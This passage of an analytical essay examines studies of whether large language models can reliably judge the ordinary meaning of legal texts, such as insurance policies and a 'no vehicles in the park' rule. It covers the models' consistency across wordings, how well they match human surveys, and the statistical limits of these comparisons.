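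The double negative can't explain most of the inconsistency, because the simpler question "Do you disagree that John is covered?" caused more of it across all the models. Purushothama and colleagues removed the four most disruptive forms of the question, which had produced 67 percent of the minority answers, but the remaining five all gave the same answer in only 33 percent of cases. Five coin flips would all match about 6 percent of the time, so the models were responding to the scenarios to some extent. But it is hard to believe that ordinary readers would contradict themselves in two-thirds of cases over such small changes.

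The choice of models limits the result more than the choice of questions does. Most of the 15 are small or have had little training beyond prediction and instruction-following. The researchers chose them to test whether, as Judge Newsom's argument implies, exposure to a great deal of text is enough to make a model reliable on ordinary meaning. The results are strong evidence that it isn't, but weak evidence about the products a judge would use in December 2026. A follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found a reasoning version of GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording. Purushothama and colleagues allow that newer systems may do better, but put the burden of proof on those who want courts to use them.

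### Models that agree with themselves

Three of the 15 models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when the question was in plain yes-or-no form. Both versions of Llama-1B answered that every claim was covered, and the tuned Llama-8B answered that none was. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to a stopped clock, because an answer that never changes will sometimes be correct by coincidence.

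A model can score well on robustness by giving the same judgment on almost every claim, even if that judgment has little to do with what the insurance policies say. After GPT-4, the two models that most often gave the same judgment on at least seven of the nine forms were the tuned Gemma, in 98 scenarios, and the tuned Llama-8B, in 93. The tuned Gemma judged 131 claims covered, and the tuned Llama-8B judged none covered. A model that repeats the same word, rather than the same judgment, looks confused instead, though its answers also have little to do with the policies. If it always answers "yes" and always picks option A, the nine forms will split five to four on every scenario, because those answers mean "covered" in five forms and "not covered" in the other four. The tuned Llama-1B split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios.

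The same difficulty affects a commercial reply to Choi. *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber et al., 2025) accepts Choi's finding about chatbots and proposes a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. It reports that the authors' own classifier, Arbitrus, was perfectly consistent across all the wordings in a "mini-Choi test," and it calls Choi's test "the defining test of judicial qualification." The authors have a commercial interest in the result. An earlier paper on the product, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), lists Kimo Gandall as chief executive of the company that owns Arbitrus.

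Perfect consistency would be an advantage over the models Choi tested, because it would make prompt shopping pointless, but a consistent system can still be wrong. A fixed set of categories doesn't guarantee consistency either. Purushothama and colleagues in effect used their models as classifiers, since they allowed only "covered" and "not covered" and ignored any other output, and the judgments still changed with the wording. If Arbitrus is more consistent, the reason must be how its makers built and trained it. The earlier paper reports that a trial on 100 hypothetical disputes produced no invented material, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. These results are useful for assessing an automated arbitrator, but they don't show whether it reads contracts as the parties or the public would.

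Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein separate these issues in *Generative Misinterpretation*, where they say that any empirical method of interpretation must bridge two gaps. The reliability gap concerns whether the method is consistent and reproducible enough to trust when the stakes are high. Repeatability and robustness to wording both fall under this gap. The epistemic gap concerns whether the method measures what its users say it measures. They judge the results of experiments by Arbel and Hoffman's camp "brittle and frequently arbitrary," which is a failure of reliability. A classifier could be consistent enough to bridge the reliability gap and still not measure what its users say it does.

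On the second gap, they reject four reasons that supporters give for trusting the answers: the size of the training data, numerical measurements of the models' output, the persuasiveness of the text, and the supposed predictability of algorithms. The numerical measurements are the most relevant to the experiments here. Arbel and Hoffman's score of 41 and Choi's relative probabilities are exact, but they describe a model's output, and connecting them to what a contract meant to anyone requires a further argument. Purushothama and colleagues compared model answers with human answers, found at best a moderate correlation, and treat that comparison as one way of measuring this gap.

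Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, used court decisions as the standard instead. He tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could tell ambiguous legal text from unambiguous text in eight cases from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, and used the model's probabilities to measure its confidence. Its assessment differed from the court's half the time, as a coin flip would on average. With only eight cases, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. Purushothama and colleagues also caution against treating such probabilities as confidence. Court decisions are also a doubtful standard for ambiguity, because judges differ over how clear a text must be to count as unambiguous. In *Ellington*, the majority found the contract unambiguous but a dissent found it ambiguous, so a model could have disagreed with the court while reaching the same conclusion as one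 of its judges.

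## Whether the answers match those of ordinary speakers

Claims about ordinary meaning are claims about how the public understands words, so the public's own answers are a better standard for testing LLMs than court decisions. Engel and McAdams made one of the first comparisons between LLM answers and the public's, and had a draft accepted for publication before Judge Newsom wrote his opinion in *Snell*. They are cautiously hopeful, arguing that a model can supply useful evidence very cheaply if the user asks in the right way, but that asking in the wrong way produces "a form of junk science."

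### Twenty-five possible vehicles

They used an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly bans cars but may or may not ban bicycles and roller skates. Kevin Tobia turned the example into a survey for *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020). He asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whether each of 25 objects was a vehicle. Ninety-seven percent said yes to a truck, 67 percent to a bicycle, 51 percent to a wheelchair, 32 percent to a skateboard, 19 percent to a drone and 5 percent to crutches.

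The survey also has errors. Tobia recruited 2,835 people but divided them among several tasks. Every percentage for the 25 objects corresponds to a whole number of people out of 73, which suggests that only about 73 people judged each object. With 73 people, a result of 51 percent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Seven percent of respondents also said that a vehicle is not a vehicle, so some were probably not paying attention.

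Engel and McAdams chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over the more capable GPT-4 because they wanted to see how divided the answers were and feared GPT-4 would give the majority answer too often. They set the temperature to 1, asked about each object 100 times, and used the answers to estimate the share of people who would say yes. They tried four ways of asking the question.

| What they asked about each object | What GPT-3.5 Turbo answered | p-value |
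|---|---|---|
| Is it a vehicle? | Yes every time for 11 objects, no every time for 3 | 0.0054 |
| Define "vehicle," then say whether this is one | Yes every time for 12 objects | 0.0018 |
| What percentage of people said yes? | Averages near 50 for almost every object | 0.0019 |
| How many people said yes, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all"? | Close to the survey for likely vehicles, too high for several unlikely ones | 0.2798 |

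The first prompt is a direct query like Judge Newsom's, and it produced answers far less divided than the public's. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified a bicycle as a vehicle in all 100 runs, while a third of people said it was not one. It also classified the wheelchair, the toy car and the drone as vehicles more than 85 percent of the time, compared with 51, 30 and 19 percent of people. Asking for a definition first made the answers even more one-sided. One definition was "a machine that is designed or used to transport people or goods," and after writing such a rule, a model may be less likely to treat a bicycle as a borderline case.

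The last two prompts asked the model to guess how participants in an experiment had answered, rather than give its own view. When it had to reply with a number from 0 to 100, its guesses were scattered over the whole range, so nearly all the averages fell near the middle. Replacing the numbers with seven phrases (a Likert scale) corrected much of this. Engel and McAdams suggest that language models handle quantities better in words than in numbers, which fits the results.

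### What the statistical test can show

The p-values come from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers are distributed differently. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Only the verbal scale had a p-value above 0.05. Engel and McAdams call its fit "reasonably good" but acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

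The test finds the cutoff where the two lists differ most. For example, 11 of the 25 objects got a yes from fewer than half the people. If a model put only 4 objects below half, the gap at that cutoff would be 7 objects. If that is the largest gap, the p-value is about 0.28, like the one for the verbal scale. With only 25 objects, the gap must reach 10 before the p-value falls below 0.05, so a model can be badly wrong about several objects and still pass.

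The test also doesn't account for which percentage belongs to which object. A model that reproduced all of Tobia's percentages but swapped the ones for the truck and the crutches would still get a perfect result.

To illustrate how a court might use the method, Engel and McAdams imagine a dispute over a drone in a park. The model's estimate for the drone on the verbal scale was 76 percent. The court reasons that this makes a drone too much like a vehicle to be let in, and that an object would have to be as unlike a vehicle as a pogo stick, at 15.5 percent. But the people in Tobia's survey rated the drone at 19 percent, almost as low as the pogo stick at 15 percent. The method would therefore have led the court to the wrong conclusion, even though Engel and McAdams had already checked it on the word "drone."

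Choosing the best of four prompts also makes the method look better than it is, because Engel and McAdams already had the survey results when they chose. A fairer test would use the chosen prompt, unchanged, on another word that people had been surveyed about. Engel and McAdams had only one survey, and they recommend many more tests before evidence from language models appears in judicial opinions. Until then, they would use it only alongside other evidence.

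### Stating the rule and its purpose

When Engel and McAdams next told the model that they were asking because of a rule against vehicles in the park, most of the estimates fell, including the one for a drone, which went from 76 to 55 percent. They also tried four other rules, which concerned drunk driving, owners' liability for accidents, heavier punishment for crimes committed with a vehicle, and a census of vehicles. The estimates varied much more by object than by rule. For example, the estimate for a bicycle was 82 percent under the punishment rule and 70 percent under the drunk-driving rule. The estimates were generally higher for the two criminal rules, which troubled Engel and McAdams because courts are supposed to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor.

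When they stated a purpose for the park rule, the model began to count too many objects as vehicles under the prompt that had worked best. They revised the prompt so that the model first listed five objects the rule was probably meant to cover, and found the new results "much more plausible." They then compared six purposes, including preventing accidents, saving space and reducing noise and pollution. The estimate for an automobile was 78 percent if the purpose was to prevent accidents and 82 percent if it was to save space. One of the largest differences was for the pogo stick, whose estimate was 36 percent if the purpose was to reduce noise and pollution and 50 percent if it was to prevent accidents.

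Engel and McAdams infer that stating a purpose would make little difference to the public either. But they had no survey of people who had read these purposes, so they relied on their own sense of what was plausible, which the method was supposed to improve on. The need to change the prompt also suggests that a good fit on one task may not carry over even to a closely related one.

With 100 runs, the difference between 78 and 82 percent could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs it would be statistically significant, and with enough runs any difference would be, so a court would have to decide how large a difference matters. Extra runs are easy to do, but they only measure the model more precisely and provide no information about people.

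Finally, Engel and McAdams asked how people in the 1950s would have understood "vehicle." The estimate for the drone was 41 percent when they asked about it directly and 22 percent when they first asked about the general scope of the word. The estimates ranged from 22 to 76 percent. Engel and McAdams see this range as an advantage because it could show the parties that they really disagree about how to interpret the rule, but it also gives each side a number to cite.

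### Simulating the people in the survey

*The ordinary meaning bot* (Kruse, 2025) reports a much closer match using GPT-4o. Kruse created 2,835 imaginary participants with ten characteristics, such as age, education and vehicle ownership, in proportions meant to resemble those of Mechanical Turk workers. He sorted them into groups of 25 similar people and had GPT-4o predict each group's answers on the seven-phrase scale 50 times. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.915.

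The 91.5 percent figure is the value the test gives when the largest gap is 4 of the 25 objects, not the chance that the two sets match. Kruse's chart is better evidence because it compares the objects one by one and shows close agreement on nearly all of them.

But GPT-4o may partly have been recalling the survey's answers, since Tobia published his results in 2020 and later articles discussed them. Kruse replies that recall can't be the whole explanation, because the published figures are averages and should have helped Engel and McAdams, who asked for averages, more than they helped him. His argument would be more convincing if both studies had used the same model, since GPT-4o may have memorized more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Kruse's prompts also asked roughly what percentage of each group would say yes, and a model that had memorized the published averages could have used them for every group.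 A new survey on a word that nobody has studied would show whether the model can match ordinary speakers' answers without recalling them.

Kruse also included a hint that online survey participants vary in how attentive they are. This may help a model reproduce Tobia's stranger results, such as the 5 percent who called crutches a vehicle. But a court wants to know how ordinary readers understand a word, so a good method should not copy survey errors caused by careless answers.

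Kruse has turned the method into an online tool that fixes the prompt and the temperature, which makes it harder for users to shop for a prompt that gives the answer they want. The tool has not yet been shown to be accurate for words other than "vehicle".

### People and models on insurance claims

Purushothama and colleagues ran a broader test, using 138 insurance scenarios that involve many different terms. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had already judged the scenarios, with about 30 answers to each. For each scenario, the researchers subtracted the probability a model gave to "not covered" from the probability it gave to "covered." They then fitted a straight line to see how well this difference predicted the share of people who answered "covered."

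They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the line accounts for. It is 1 if the line predicts every scenario exactly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the overall average. GPT-4 had the best fit, with an R² of 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question. The instruction-tuned Llama-70B reached 0.52, and none of the other 13 models exceeded 0.27, even on the wording that gave it the best fit. On some negated questions the relationship was reversed, so models favored "covered" more strongly where fewer people did.

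The survey had 30 people per scenario, which gives an even split a margin of error of about 18 points, so even a perfect model of the public would not reach an R² of 1. But GPT-4's confidence also failed to reflect how divided people were. As its answer moved from certainly "not covered" to certainly "covered," the share of people the regression line predicted would answer "covered" rose by only about 52 points. A judge who saw GPT-4 give one answer with near certainty could easily overestimate how many people agreed.

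The researchers also found that GPT-4 predicted the majority's answer in 83 percent of scenarios, while a program that always answered "covered" would have been right in 61 percent. The 83 percent is somewhat generous, because they used the human answers to choose the threshold at which a model's output would count as "covered." For GPT-4, a scenario counted as "covered" even if the model gave that answer a probability of only 40 percent. A judge with a new dispute would not have the human answers needed to set this threshold.

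In one scenario, a sculptor named Belinda fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint leaks through the floor and damages the walls. Her policy covers "Escape of Water," which it defines as damage from a sudden and unexpected "flow of water from an internal source," with a burst pipe and a faulty appliance as examples. Only 17 percent of people said she was covered, presumably because paint isn't water. GPT-4 favored "covered" by about 92 percent to 8.

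The wording of the question may explain part of this mistake. The prompt focused on how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source," and a bathtub inside the house arguably is one. The claim fails because of the phrase "flow of water," which the prompt did not single out. Even so, the question was whether Belinda was covered, and a careful reader would have noticed the paint. Courts face a similar risk, because a lawyer can write a prompt that emphasizes the favorable half of a definition without misquoting it.

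### Compared with perfection or with judges

Martínez reached a similar figure in *Traditional and Computational Canons* but drew the opposite conclusion. He asked judges, lawyers, laypeople and LLMs questions about ordinary or plain meaning taken from American cases. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 percent of the items, and on 83 percent of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concludes that under controlled conditions LLMs can track public consensus at least as well as courts do.

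Purushothama and colleagues accept that the two sets of results are broadly compatible, but they think judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. They compare the model with a tool that a court could safely rely on, while Martínez compares it with the judges who decide these questions now. Kruse defends Martínez's comparison, arguing that the only question is whether LLMs do better than intuition, dictionaries and corpus methods.

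Kruse is right that a court can't choose a perfect method if none exists. But matching judges' accuracy would be enough only if the model replaced the judge, which Judge Newsom doesn't propose. If the model is an additional source, its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the judge. Suppose a judge matches the public 75 percent of the time and a model 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated. They would agree in 65 percent of cases and be right about 92 percent of the time when they did. If they tended to make the same mistakes, their agreement would add much less, and might only make the judge more confident in a wrong answer. The two accuracy rates don't show how much their mistakes overlap.

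### Newer models

Later work suggests that models have improved faster at answering consistently across different wordings than at matching ordinary speakers. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider adapted the insurance scenarios, collected new human answers, and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues, who summarize the study, report that it used fewer wordings than the nine in their own. GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively consistent across wordings, but its answers still did not correlate well enough with people's.

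Prompt shopping is harder with a more robust model, but a judge who tries several wordings, as Newsom advises, may get the same unusual answer every time and have no warning that the public disagrees. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review that covers both studies, likewise finds that leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones and that their answers correlate somewhat with people's, but that they can still give implausible yes-or-no answers. Even GPT-5 is more than a year old as of December 2026, so these results don't show how the newest models would do.

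*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of a related task, offers a way to investigate why models and people differ. It compares how they fill gaps in contracts, where the text doesn't settle what the parties should do. On one question people did much better than the models, which had probably given too much weight to a section on prices. When the models were given only the contracts' titles, their answers seemed to reflect general expectations about such deals. For an artist's contract with unusual terms, their accuracy without the text fell to barely above chance.

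The same check would be useful in tests of ordinary meaning. If a model still answered that Belinda was covered when the prompt left out the policy's definition, its answer would probably reflect what home insurance usually covers rather than an interpretation of "flow of water."

### Whether agreement would be enough

Some critics would object even to a model that matched the public perfectly. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), argue that a poll of speakers is not a legitimate ground for a judgment. *Generative Misinterpretation* makes the related point that society accepts judges' opinions as legitimate because judges reason from legal sources to a conclusion. A survey result contains no such reasoning. In Tobia's survey, 93 percent of people called an ambulance a vehicle, but that hardly justifies fining an ambulance driver who enters the park to collect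 an injured jogger.

Textualists reply that a court must know what the words mean before applying them, and that their meaning is a question of fact. At a Supreme Court argument in 2020, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle such questions would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Textualists also argue that people have fair notice of the law only if its words mean what they expect. Engel and McAdams caution, however, that most people don't learn the law by reading statutes.

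Engel and McAdams are not textualists, but they defend the use of such evidence with a thought experiment. A judge must decide whether a town's ban on vehicles in the park covers bicycles. The judge finds an excellent survey of the town's residents, but the page with the result is missing. The judge knows only that either 99 percent or 1 percent of residents think a bicycle is a vehicle. Few judges, textualist or not, would decide the case without looking for the page.

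This is a good argument for considering the evidence, but 99 percent agreement is rare in real surveys. In Tobia's survey, 67 percent of people said that a bicycle is a vehicle. A court that fined a cyclist on that basis would still have to explain why the other third should have known that the law covered bicycles.
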